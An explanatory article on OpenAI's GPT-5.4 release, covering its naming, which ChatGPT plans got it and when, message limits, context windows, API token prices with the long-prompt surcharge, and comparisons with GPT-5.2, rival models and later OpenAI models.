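# GPT-5.4: versions, prices and the retirement of GPT-5.2 Thinking

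## How OpenAI names, sells and replaces its models

GPT-5.4 is a large language model that OpenAI, the maker of the ChatGPT chatbot, released on 5 March 2026. It replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking, which paying ChatGPT users had used for harder questions since December 2025. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, gave a higher price for developers and 5 June 2026 as the date when GPT-5.2 Thinking would leave ChatGPT altogether. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

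The part of the announcement about availability is short but hard for a newcomer to follow. The model is called GPT-5.4 Thinking in one place and gpt-5.4 in another. "Pro" is the name of both a subscription and a model, and one plan appears under a name that OpenAI had dropped six months earlier.

### ChatGPT, Codex and the API

ChatGPT is a website and app with a free tier and flat-rate monthly subscriptions. The API (application programming interface) lets a developer's program send text to a model and get text back, and the developer pays by the amount of text, measured in tokens. Paying for one does not cover the other. For example, a ChatGPT Business subscription does not include API usage, according to OpenAI's help pages. A change in API prices therefore does not have to affect subscription prices. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it charged developers more per token than it had for GPT-5.1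 but left subscription prices unchanged (*Introducing GPT-5.2*, 2025).

OpenAI sells Codex, its coding agent, both ways. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a job in many steps, in this case reading, writing and running code. Since 27 August 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, people have been able to sign in to Codex's command-line tool and editor extension with a ChatGPT account, and their plan covers the usage up to a limit. They can also use an API key and pay per token.

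### Tokens, reasoning effort and the context window

Models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI quotes API prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (everything the developer sends), a lower rate for cached input (prompt text repeated from a recent request) and a much higher rate for output. The text bill for a request is the sum of these three charges.

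A reasoning model produces intermediate working before it answers, and OpenAI bills the tokens of that working as output. A 200-token reply that follows 5,000 tokens of working counts as 5,200 output tokens. To estimate costs, a developer therefore needs to know how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token.

Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much of this working the model does. In the API, the levels are none, low, medium, high and xhigh, the last of which OpenAI added with GPT-5.2. ChatGPT has separate settings, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 as a choice of "thinking time". Plus and Business users could pick Standard (the default) or Extended, and Pro users could also pick Light or Heavy.

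The two sets of effort settings do not match exactly, which affects comparisons in benchmark tables. In the GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI reported results on GDPval, its test of office work across 44 occupations. GPT-5.4's work matched or beat a professional's in 83.0% of comparisons, against 70.9% for GPT-5.2. But OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at xhigh and GPT-5.2 at Heavy, neither of which Plus subscribers could choose. OpenAI describes Heavy in a footnote as slightly lower, so some of the gap may come from the difference in settings.

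The context window is the most tokens a model can handle in one request, which takes in the conversation so far, any files and the answer. It varies with the product and the plan as well as the model. In ChatGPT the window for Thinking was 196,000 tokens until 20 February 2026, when OpenAI raised it to 256,000, half for input and half for output. (A guide for staff and students at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, by Taylor (2026), gave the 196,000 figure on 19 February and was out of date the next day. Its advice still holds: when a chat fills the window, start a new one or summarize the earlier part.)

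Instant, the faster model, has a much smaller context window. In June 2026 it was 16,000 tokens on the Free plan and 32,000 on Plus, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. The window of up to a million tokens in the GPT-5.4 announcement applied to the API and, experimentally, to Codex. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking had the same window as GPT-5.2 Thinking.

### Instant, Thinking and Pro

OpenAI offered ChatGPT users three GPT-5.2 models, called Instant, Thinking and Pro. Instant is for everyday questions, how-tos and translation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) describes it as the model without reasoning steps. Thinking works through a problem before answering, and OpenAI recommended it for coding, long documents, mathematics and planning. Pro uses more computation than Thinking and is for difficult questions where the user is willing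 to wait.

Users can choose a model from a menu called the model picker, or leave the choice to ChatGPT, which may switch from Instant to Thinking for a hard question. OpenAI removed this automatic switching for Free and Go users on the day GPT-5.2 launched. Those users then got Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu in the message box.

In the API, developers use the name gpt-5.2 for the Thinking model and gpt-5.2-chat-latest for Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat*, a reference page for developers, gpt-5.2-chat-latest points to whichever GPT-5.2 snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time, so the model can change without any change to a developer's code.

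ChatGPT no longer has the menu that the March announcement describes. In June 2026 OpenAI renamed Standard, Extended and Heavy to Medium, High and Extra High and removed Light. By late October, paying users chose a level of effort on a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

### The plans

Free and Go are the cheapest plans. Go is a subscription with more messages, larger uploads and longer memory than Free, and OpenAI had extended it to 98 countries by the end of October 2025. In February 2026 the company began testing advertisements on both plans in the United States. Plus costs $20 a month. Pro cost $200 a month when GPT-5.4 came out, and on 9 April 2026 OpenAI added a $100 version with lower usage limits. The Pro plan includes the Pro model, but some other plans do too.

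The remaining plans are for organizations. Business is a workspace that a team can buy online, with a minimum of two paid seats. It was called Team until 29 August 2025, when OpenAI changed only the name, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business General FAQ*. The GPT-5.4 announcement still uses the old name, listing "Plus, Team, and Pro users".

Enterprise is for larger deployments under a contract, and Edu is for universities. On both, administrators have some control over when users get a new model. OpenAI's training site describes an "early access" switch that, when on, lets eligible users in the workspace receive new models as they launch.

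### GPT-5.2 Thinking before March 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini 3. Altman told staff to put off advertising plans and work on the models instead, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's executives denied rushing the release.

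Paid plans got GPT-5.2 first. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 Thinking for professional work, and it scored 70.9% on GDPval, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. To use the new spreadsheet and presentation features in ChatGPT, users needed a Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise plan and had to select the Thinking or Pro model.

Over the next two months, OpenAI changed how long the model worked on a question without changing the model's name. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the time for the Standard and Light settings after observing that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened the time for Extended. On 3 February, OpenAI reduced Standard again slightly. On 4 February, it restored Extended to its previous level but kept the cuts to Standard and Light.

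So for 25 days, people who had picked Extended for longer reasoning were getting less of it. OpenAI's two public logs, the *ChatGPT Release Notes* and the *Model Release Notes*, have no entry for 10 January. Each covers the whole episode in a single entry dated 4 February. OpenAI gave no figures for any of the cuts.

This affects any comparison between GPT-5.2 and its successor. A user who judged GPT-5.2 Thinking on Extended in late January was using a weaker setting than one who judged it in December. The same label can also mean a different amount of thinking on a new model, because OpenAI tunes each model separately. It warns that thinking time is "not directly comparable across different models".

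### Why there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the day after it repaired Extended. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) describes the model as 25% faster and as combining the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex, a specialized model, with the general reasoning of GPT-5.2. The gains were mostly in programming and operating a computer. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, it scored 77.3% against 62.2% for GPT-5.2. On GDPval the two tied at 70.9%. Paid users could use the new model wherever Codex ran, with API access to follow. GPT-5.2 Thinking remained in ChatGPT.

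OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to all ChatGPT users on 3 March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) describes it as an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, with more accurate answers, better use of web search and fewer needless caveats. Analytics Vidhya's *New Update Makes GPT-5.3 Instant More Useful For Everyday Tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said Thinking and Pro versions would follow soon. They came out two days later as GPT-5.4, not GPT-5.3.

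| Name for users | Name in the API | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | gpt-5.2-chat-latest | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | gpt-5.2 | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | gpt-5.2-pro | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (in Codex) | gpt-5.3-codex (added later) | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | 3 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | gpt-5.4 | 5 March 2026 |
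| GPT-5.4 Pro | gpt-5.4-pro | 5 March 2026 |

There was never a "5.3 Thinking", and the only reasoning model numbered 5.3 was the Codex one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. OpenAI did not explain why the two launches came so close together, according to a DeepLearning.AI article comparing GPT-5.4 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

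GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first mainline reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the name reflected that jump and simplified the choice of model in Codex. The second reason makes sense for programmers, because a "GPT-5.3 Thinking" would have looked like an alternative to GPT-5.3-Codex, while 5.4 is plainly the later model.

OpenAI added that its Instant and Thinking models would "evolve at different speeds". In practice, this meant that its three models no longer all shared one version number. From 5 March, the successor to GPT-5.2 Instant was numbered 5.3 and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking was numbered 5.4.

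### Retirement, deprecation and shutdown

When a new model replaces an old one in ChatGPT, paying users can usually keep choosing the old one for a while from the Legacy Models section of the model picker. OpenAI has done this since at least August 2025, when it returned GPT-4o, an older favourite, to the picker for all paying users a few days after GPT-5 had replaced it. The company said it would give notice before removing GPT-4o again, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In June 2026, OpenAI stated its general rule that a model stays in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor comes out. The model is then retired, which means it disappears from ChatGPT and old conversations continue on a newer model.

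OpenAI retires models from the API on a separate schedule. Its API deprecations page distinguishes active models from deprecated ones, which still work but have an announced shutdown date, and from those past that date, which no longer accept requests through the standard API. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. For specialized variants, including the chat and Codex ones, it promises three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks.

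GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT more than a year before its planned shutdown in the API. GPT-5.2 superseded it on 11 December 2025, and OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT 90 days later, on 11 March 2026. Developers could still use gpt-5.1 through the API. OpenAI did not announce its deprecation there until 1 October 2026 and has set the shutdown for 1 April 2027.

OpenAI does not always keep the terms distinct. The summary of its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes GPT-4o as "deprecated in ChatGPT" on the day it was removed. Users get confused too. In June 2026, a user started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice, despite Aug 10 shutdown date*. The user had found the August date in the deprecation documents, which cover the API and set no dates for ChatGPT.

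## Who got which version of GPT-5.4

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4 Thinking to Plus, Team and Pro subscribers and let administrators turn it on for Enterprise and Edu workspaces. GPT-5.4 Pro went to the Pro and Enterprise plans. Free users and subscribers to Go, a paid plan, got neither model.

| Plan | GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch | GPT-5.4 Pro at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No |
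| Go | No | No |
| Plus | Yes | No |
| Team (the old name for Business) | Yes | No |
| Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | If an administrator turned on early access | Yes |
| Edu | If an administrator turned on early access | No |

OpenAI named only the plans that got each model, so a "No" in the table means that OpenAI left the plan off its list.

The launch changed little for people who used ChatGPT without choosing a model. GPT-5.3 Instant, released two days earlier, remained the default, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking*. Plus subscribers got GPT-5.4 when they chose Thinking or when ChatGPT switched to it for a hard question.

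### Two models, sometimes reported as three

Some early coverage counted an extra model. TechCrunch's launch report, which Briefly's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with Pro and Thinking versions* reposted, mentioned a "standard version" of GPT-5.4 as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The next day, the blog Intellibrain (2026) listed three tiers: a standard model for developers, a Thinking variant for ChatGPT subscribers, and Pro.

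GPT-5.4 came in only two versions. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing GPT-5.4 "in ChatGPT (as GPT‑5.4 Thinking)", so Thinking is the ChatGPT name for the model that developers call gpt-5.4. OpenAI's reference page for developers, *GPT-5.4*, lists one dated snapshot and no separate Thinking version. The Decoder and Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-5.4 Flagship Model* both described the naming correctly.

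The mistake is easy to make, because GPT-5.4 can run without any reasoning. Developers do this by setting the reasoning effort to none, which saves time and tokens but can make the answers much worse. On τ²-bench Telecom, a simulated customer-service test, GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% with reasoning effort set to xhigh and 64.3% with it set to none. ChatGPT users couldn't turn off GPT-5.4's reasoning, and used GPT-5.3 Instant for quick replies.

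GPT-5.4 Pro has its own name in the API, gpt-5.4-pro, and its own price. Some requests take several minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 pro*, and developers cannot set its reasoning effort below medium. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether Codex users got it. The launch statement mentions Pro only for ChatGPT and the API, while a guide for workplace users, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro* (2026), also includes Codex.

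Intellibrain also told free users that they would get GPT-5.4 whenever ChatGPT routed a question to it, which is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI did not list the Free plan among those getting GPT-5.4, and it had ended automatic switching for Free and Go users in December.

### When access began

The launch statement is good evidence of which plans were entitled to GPT-5.4, but not of when the model appeared in a particular account. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking was available "starting today", but also that GPT-5.4 was "rolling out gradually today" in ChatGPT and Codex. It gave no time by which every eligible account would have the model, so a Plus subscriber who could not find it that evening may still have been waiting for the rollout. OpenAI made both models available to developers in the API immediately.

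A new feature let users add instructions while GPT-5.4 Thinking was still working on an answer. It came first to the ChatGPT website and the Android app, and iPhone users were to get it later.

For organizations, the date members got GPT-5.4 depended on whether early access was turned on. OpenAI says that if it was off, members had to wait for the early access period to end, typically about seven days after launch. For GPT-5.4, that would have been around 12 March.

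The early access switch stays on until an administrator turns it off. OpenAI had also left GPT-5.3 Instant off by default for Enterprise and Edu, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes*. An administrator who turned on early access to get GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March would have received GPT-5.4 automatically two days later.

Neither those release notes nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* have an entry for the launch of GPT-5.4. The closest evidence of a date for Enterprise and Edu is a notice of 11 March about the retirement of GPT-5.1, in which OpenAI told these customers that their old GPT-5.1 conversations would continue on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI evidently expected workspaces to have the new models by then, but the notice does not prove that all of them did.

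### Message limits

Guides to ChatGPT from spring 2026 commonly give a limit of 3,000 GPT-5.4 Thinking messages a week. *OpenAI Tightened ChatGPT Limits* (2026), an article by the software company PAS7 Studio, attributed the number to OpenAI's help page on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 and applied it to Plus and Business. Users who reached the limit could no longer select the model manually. Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026) gave the same figure for Plus but described Business as nearly unlimited.

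This is difficult to check against OpenAI's own words because the company rewrites the help page for each new model. In June 2026 the page covered GPT-5.5, with no weekly Thinking limit for Plus, and it now covers GPT-6.

The figure is still probably right. Particle's *OpenAI Reinstates Legacy Models and Caps GPT-5 Thinking* reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5 Thinking, the 2025 model, to 3,000 messages a week. *ChatGPT Plus Limits 2026* (Ejaz, 2026) reported that OpenAI listed the same limit for GPT-5.5 Thinking on Plus and Business. GPT-5.4 came between these two models, so a different limit would be odd.

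3,000 messages a week is nearly 430 a day, far more than most people would type. Under the June rules, a message did not count toward the manual Thinking limits if ChatGPT switched from Instant to Thinking by itself.

The cheaper plans had much tighter limits. In June, Go users could send 10 messages every five hours with Thinking turned on. OpenAI gave no fixed number for the Free plan and said the limit could change with demand. Zenken reported that free users got one GPT-5.4 Thinking message a day, but its article is unreliable on this plan because it also says they got 10 GPT-5.4 messages every five hours, a limit its own summary table lists under GPT-5.3 Instant.

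Pro subscribers had unlimited access to GPT-5.4, subject to OpenAI's rules against sharing accounts, reselling access and extracting data automatically.

### Thinking time, context and missing features

The thinking-time settings also depended on the plan, and only Pro users could choose Light or Heavy. This was already true before GPT-5.4, and OpenAI still described the same limit in June for GPT-5.5. At that point the control worked only on the website, and a user's choice there did not carry over to the phone app.

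ChatGPT and the API differed most in the size of the context window. OpenAI left the window for Thinking in ChatGPT at 256,000 tokens, which applied only when the user selected Thinking manually. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro could handle 1,050,000 tokens in the API, with at most 128,000 of output. Codex had a standard window of 272,000 tokens and an experimental larger one. Requests that exceeded the standard window used up a user's allowance at twice the normal rate.

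Even on the $200 plan, ChatGPT subscribers did not get the million-token window, so they could not load a very large set of documents into a conversation.

Pro subscribers may have had a larger context window with GPT-5.4 than everyone else. In June, OpenAI listed 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Thinking on the Pro plan and 256,000 on other paid plans. An undated summary of OpenAI's plan page, *ChatGPT Plans*, lists the 400,000 figure alongside GPT-5.4, which weakly suggests that the larger window came before GPT-5.5.

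OpenAI's help pages conflict on the size of the context window for Enterprise. In June, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, which covers those plans' models and limits, gave 196,000 tokens for Thinking, while the general help page gave 256,000 for all paid plans. The lower number matches the ChatGPT limit before 20 February, so OpenAI may have forgotten to update the Enterprise page.

Pro also lacked some of Thinking's features. According to the June help page, apps, memory, image generation and Canvas (ChatGPT's editor for documents and code) were not available with Pro. GPT-5.5 Thinking supported every tool in ChatGPT. Someone who switched from Thinking to Pro for a better answer would therefore get one that didn't use the details ChatGPT had remembered about them.

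Those restrictions are for GPT-5.5 Pro, and the one on image generation may not have applied to GPT-5.4 Pro. On 21 April, OpenAI announced a new image model and told paying users that they could use its "images with thinking" mode by selecting a Thinking or Pro model.

### The new model picker and GPT-5.4 mini

On 17 March OpenAI simplified the model picker, making the main choices Instant, Thinking and Pro, depending on the plan. Automatic switching, previously a choice called Auto, became a setting under a "Configure" button, next to the older models and the thinking-time control. On 28 April OpenAI moved the website's picker into the message box for Plus, Pro and Business users, and put the thinking-time control back in the picker. Enterprise and Edu users got the same changes on 6 May.

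On 18 March, 13 days after the launch, OpenAI added GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, to ChatGPT. Users on the cheaper Free and Go plans could use it by opening the "+" menu in the message box and selecting "Thinking". This was their first access to any GPT-5.4 model.

The label "Thinking" was confusing because it meant GPT-5.4 mini on Free and Go but GPT-5.4 Thinking on Plus. A free user and a Plus subscriber could both truthfully say they had used ChatGPT's Thinking model, even though they had used different models.

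On the other plans, GPT-5.4 mini was a fallback. When users reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, ChatGPT continued with the mini model, so they could still get answers with some reasoning. Nobody could select it by name, because OpenAI left it out of the model picker. (GPT-5.3 Instant mini, which OpenAI added on 9 April, did the same job for people who ran out of GPT-5.3 Instant messages.)

Enterprise administrators could also make GPT-5.4 mini the model that Auto switched to for reasoning, in place of the full GPT-5.4 Thinking. This could save money on contracts with flexible pricing, where an organization spends credits as its members use ChatGPT. In June, OpenAI charged no credits for the mini model, and members could still pick the full model if their workspace allowed it.

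### Subscription prices

In March 2026, Go cost $8 a month in the United States, Plus $20 and Pro $200, according to Zenken. Business cost $25 to $30 per user, and Enterprise customers had to ask for a price. An individual therefore paid $20 a month for GPT-5.4 Thinking and $200 a month for GPT-5.4 Pro.

On 2 April, OpenAI cut the price of a standard Business seat by $5 a month, though the exact reduction could vary by region. According to Zenken, the new price was between $20 and $25. Existing customers got a credit for the difference on their current bill. The same day, OpenAI introduced Business seats that covered only Codex, with charges for usage instead of a monthly fee.

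The $100 Pro plan followed on 9 April. It included GPT-5.4 Pro, so the cheapest individual subscription with that model now cost half as much. The two Pro plans had the same core features but different usage limits. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed the $100 plan as having five times the usage of Plus, and the $200 plan 20 times.

| Plan | Monthly price | Usage compared with Plus | Price per Plus-sized allowance |
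|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 | 1× | $20 |
| Pro | $100 | 5× | $20 |
| Pro | $200 | 20× | $10 |

The $100 plan cost five times as much as Plus for five times the usage, so it offered no more usage per dollar. GPT-5.4 itself was unlimited on both Pro plans, so the multiples mattered mainly for Codex and other advanced tools. Someone who wanted GPT-5.4 Pro for occasional hard questions had little reason to pay $200. The $200 plan was better value for a heavy Codex user, although OpenAI narrowed the gap at first by doubling the Codex allowance on the $100 plan until 31 May, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*.

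Plus still cost $20, but its Codex allowance changed. As a temporary promotion ended, OpenAI rebalanced usage to support more sessions across the week and fewer long ones in a single day. PAS7 Studio saw this, the mini fallback and the new Pro plan as a way to push heavy users toward higher tiers or extra credits. That reading is fair for people who spent whole days in Codex, but less convincing for people who mostly used chat, because the weekly limit on Thinking messages appears to have been the same since GPT-5.

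Business customers had no equivalent of the $100 plan. In *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for business tiers to match the personal ones. By June, OpenAI listed Business and Edu among the plans with its Pro model, then GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI now sells three Pro plans to individuals, at $100, $200 and $500 a month.

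## What the API price list charges

The table below lists OpenAI's standard API prices in US dollars per million tokens. It includes the two GPT-5.2 models for comparison, as well as GPT-5.4 mini and the still smaller GPT-5.4 nano. The last two models' prices are from OpenAI's developer reference pages *GPT-5.4 mini* and *GPT-5.4 nano*.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
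| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | $0.175 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | $30 | $180 | No discount |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21 | $168 | No discount |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $0.02 |

GPT-5.4 costs 43% more than GPT-5.2 for input, cached or not, and 7% more for output. The Pro model's prices rose by the same percentages, so it still costs 12 times as much as the standard one. OpenAI said the higher price reflected GPT-5.4's improved capabilities, and that the model would need fewer tokens for many tasks.

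This was the second increase in three months. GPT-5.1 costs $1.25 for input and $10 for output, according to *Pricing*, OpenAI's full price list for developers. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the input price doubled and the output price rose by 50%.

Prices rose by a much larger percentage for the small models than from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's list has no mini or nano version of GPT-5.2, so the comparison here is with GPT-5 mini, at $0.25 for input and $2 for output, and GPT-5 nano, at $0.05 and $0.40. The input price tripled for mini and quadrupled for nano, while the output price rose by 125% for mini and 213% for nano.

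### What a request costs

A request with 100,000 tokens of input, about the length of a novel, and 10,000 tokens of output costs $0.40 on GPT-5.4 ($0.25 for the input and $0.15 for the output). That is 27% more than on GPT-5.2, where the same request costs $0.315.

The second column of bills is for a request in which 90,000 of the 100,000 input tokens are cached. Agents often make requests like this because they resend the whole history of a job to the model at every step.

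| Model | All input new | 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $0.40 | $0.198 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.315 | $0.173 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.12 | $0.059 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.033 | $0.016 |

Caching halves the GPT-5.4 bill and cuts the increase over GPT-5.2 from 27% to 14%. It doesn't lower the Pro bill, because OpenAI has no cached rate for that model. New API customers may not be able to send this request to Pro, because OpenAI limits accounts on its lowest paid tier to 30,000 Pro tokens a minute.

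GPT-5.4 costs developers more than GPT-5.2, and the increase depends mostly on how much input and output a program uses. Reading a 100,000-token document and returning a 500-token verdict costs 41% more, while turning a 2,000-token brief into 10,000 tokens of output costs only 8% more.

Reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output, make bills harder to predict. A higher reasoning effort doesn't change a model's price per token, as OpenAI points out, but it can change the total cost. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 output tokens above were the answer and 8,000 were reasoning. If a higher setting tripled the reasoning and the answer stayed the same length, the GPT-5.4 bill would rise from $0.40 to $0.64.

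OpenAI says GPT-5.4's reasoning effort in the API is set to "none" by default. Developers who don't change the setting therefore aren't charged for reasoning, but they get weaker answers than they would with reasoning on.

### The surcharge on long prompts

For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro prompts above 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the normal input rate and 1.5 times the normal output rate "for the full session". GPT-5.4 then costs $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $22.50 for output. GPT-5.4 Pro costs $60 for input and $270 for output.

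The higher rates apply to every token, including the first 272,000. With 300,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, the input costs $1.50 and the output $0.225, for a total of $1.725, compared with $0.90 at normal rates.

The price therefore rises sharply at the threshold. A request with exactly 272,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $0.83, and one more input token raises that to about $1.59. Anyone whose prompts are near that size has a good reason to trim them.

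The 272,000-token figure probably comes from older models. The original GPT-5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens, of which up to 128,000 could be output. That left 272,000 for input, and GPT-5 rejected anything longer. GPT-5.4 mini has the same context and output limits. OpenAI lists no long-prompt price for GPT-5.2, so the surcharge seems to apply only to prompts longer than earlier models accepted, and developers who moved their existing GPT-5.2 prompts to GPT-5.4 should not have had to pay it.

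Caching reduces the surcharge but doesn't remove it. If 280,000 of the 300,000 input tokens were cached, the request would cost $0.465, compared with $0.27 at normal rates.

A developer can also avoid the surcharge by splitting the work. Two requests, each with 150,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, cost $0.90 in total. This works for separate documents, but not if the model has to compare them all at once. Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for coding agents, recommends retrieving only the relevant passages or summarizing earlier steps. It adds that the saving compounds for agents, because the double rate would otherwise apply at each step.

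OpenAI does not define "session" on the model page, so it is unclear whether the higher rates also apply to shorter requests later in the same conversation.

GPT-5.4's context window of 1,050,000 tokens has room for 922,000 tokens of input and the maximum 128,000 of output. A request that used all of it would cost $7.49 on GPT-5.4 and $89.88 on Pro.

### Batch, flex, priority and regional processing

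OpenAI charges different prices for the same model depending on how quickly the customer needs the answer. The last column shows the cost of the request with 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens, none of them cached.

| Type of processing | Input | Output | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2.50 | $15 | $0.40 |
| Batch | $1.25 | $7.50 | $0.20 |
| Flex | $1.25 | $7.50 | $0.20 |
| Priority | $5 | $30 | $0.80 |
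| Standard, with regional processing | $2.75 | $16.50 | $0.44 |

With batch processing, a developer submits a set of jobs and OpenAI runs them over 24 hours. A flex request works more like a normal one, but the answers are slower and the service is sometimes unavailable. OpenAI's public price page, *API Pricing*, recommends flex for lower-priority work. By late November 2026 OpenAI was phasing out flex, so batch is now the safer way to get half price.

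Priority processing is for customers who want fast, reliable responses. At launch, OpenAI said priority processing gave API users the same speed as Codex's fast mode, which produced tokens up to 1.5 times as quickly. On 30 July, OpenAI renamed priority processing Fast mode. The long-prompt surcharge applies to standard, batch and flex requests, and OpenAI lists no priority rate for GPT-5.4 prompts above the threshold.

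Regional processing is for organizations that need their data to stay in a particular part of the world. It adds 10% to the price of models released on or after 5 March 2026, the day GPT-5.4 came out. GPT-5.2 has no such charge, so for customers using regional processing, moving to GPT-5.4 raised the input price by 57% and the output price by 18%, well above the increases in the main price list.

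Some tools cost extra. Web search costs $10 per 1,000 calls, so an agent that searches 20 times adds $0.20 to the bill. OpenAI's two price pages conflict on whether the text a search returns is free. The public page listed it as free in mid-2026, but the September list for developers showed that OpenAI charged for it as input. Budgeting for the charge is safer, because an agent can retrieve a lot of text.

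All of these prices are for buying directly from OpenAI, and resellers set their own. OhMyGPT charges 10% more than OpenAI, at $2.75 for input and $16.50 for output. MuAPI's *GPT-5.4 API Pricing* lists the model at $1.25 and $9, and advertises this as 29% cheaper than OpenAI. The discount from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 prices is actually 50% on input and 40% on output. MuAPI's input price is 29% lower than OpenAI's price for GPT-5.2, so MuAPI may have compared its offer with the wrong model.

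### Anthropic's and Google's prices

In March 2026 the obvious alternatives were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI API Pricing*, a comparison page from a few months later on modelpricing-ai-app.pages.dev, lists Gemini at $2 for input and $12 for output, and Sonnet at $3 and $15. At those rates, the 100,000-token request costs $0.32 on Gemini and $0.45 on Sonnet, compared with $0.40 on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 had cost about the same as Gemini, so the increase made OpenAI's model the more expensive of the two.

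Opus was more expensive, at $5 for input, twice the price of GPT-5.4.

The price order is different for long prompts. Anthropic used to charge roughly double for input once a prompt passed about 200,000 tokens, but it dropped that surcharge for both Claude models around the time of the GPT-5.4 launch, as daily.dev's *Anthropic makes a pricing change that matters for Claude's longest prompts* reported. A request with 300,000 input and 10,000 output tokens then cost $1.05 on Sonnet and $1.725 on GPT-5.4. Above OpenAI's long-prompt threshold, GPT-5.4 input cost as much as Opus input.

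These comparisons are approximate. Each company splits text into tokens differently, so the same document can contain more tokens for one model than for another. The models also use different amounts of reasoning to answer.

### From flagship to "more affordable"

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's top model for seven weeks. In March OpenAI described it on its model page as "Best intelligence at scale for agentic, coding, and professional workflows". OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April and added it to the API the next day, according to *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). GPT-5.5 cost $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output, twice the GPT-5.4 price in each case.

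OpenAI then changed its description of GPT-5.4 to "A more affordable model for coding and professional work". The price was still $2.50 and $15, which was more than GPT-5.2 cost. GPT-5.4 was "more affordable" only because OpenAI now sold a more expensive model.

GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. Its default reasoning effort is medium, while GPT-5.4's is none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. A developer who changed only the model name would therefore start paying for reasoning as well, and the bill could more than double. GPT-5.5 Pro cost the same as GPT-5.4 Pro.

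Over the summer and autumn, OpenAI released newer models that cost less than GPT-5.4. This table again shows the cost of 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens at standard rates.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | September 2026 | $2 | $12 | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $2 | $10 | $0.30 |
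| GPT-6.1 Terra | November 2026 | $1 | $5 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $1.20 |

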